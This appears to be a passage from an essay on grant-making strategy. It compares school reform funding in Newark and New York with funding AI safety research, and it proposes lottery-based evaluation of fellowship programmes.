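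Before spreading money across many sites, a funder can ask what each site could buy with its share. A grant of $39,000 might pay for some training days but is unlikely to change how a school works. With $10 million a year, a funder could give 250 schools $40,000 each or 25 schools $400,000 each. If it doesn't know which is better, it can try both amounts on a few schools before committing the rest.

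A funder can test whether a reform has consent by finding out who could undo it and asking them early what they object to. In Newark, those people were the voters who later elected Baraka. The funder can also ask whether the public body would pay for the programme from its own budget once the donor leaves. New York's small schools had an advantage here because they cost no more to run than other schools.

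Finally, the funder can agree in advance when to judge the work, and keep paying for measurement after it stops paying for the programme. The Gates Foundation kept paying for measurement in New York, and its funding of MDRC's research is a large part of the reason anyone knows that the schools succeeded. A funder that had ended the study along with the grants would probably still believe that the whole idea had failed.

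### How far schools resemble a research field

The biggest difference between schools and research is how much is gained by copying what works. If a way of running a high school works, 100 copies may help 100 times as many students. But once a laboratory has found out how to detect a certain kind of deception in AI models, 100 laboratories repeating the experiment would add very little. A research funder usually wants variety, so it has less reason to spread one design and would lose more by choosing the wrong one.

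A school funder can also see within four years whether more students are graduating, while a funder of AI safety can count only papers, trained people and tools that others use. These measures are closer to the teacher ratings than to students' results. The sites produced the ratings on schedule, but their students did not learn more. A research funder could easily get the papers, people and tools it paid for without advancing the field, and not find out.

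Consent is easier in research in one respect, because a scientist who dislikes a funder's plan can turn down the money. But in a small field with one large funder, she may have no other source of funding. The democratic objection applies more strongly to AI policy grants than to laboratory grants, because policy grants may affect millions of people who have never heard of the funder.

Training programmes are the parts of a research field that most resemble schools, and funders do copy them from place to place. They could also admit people by lottery. Suppose a fellowship has 20 places left and 60 applicants whom its reviewers cannot rank with any confidence. It could draw lots, then check two years later how many winners and losers work in the field. Six rounds would give 120 winners and 240 losers, enough to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 50% to about 66% in the share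 who work in the field. Without a comparison like this, nobody can tell how many of MATS's alumni would have gone into AI safety anyway.
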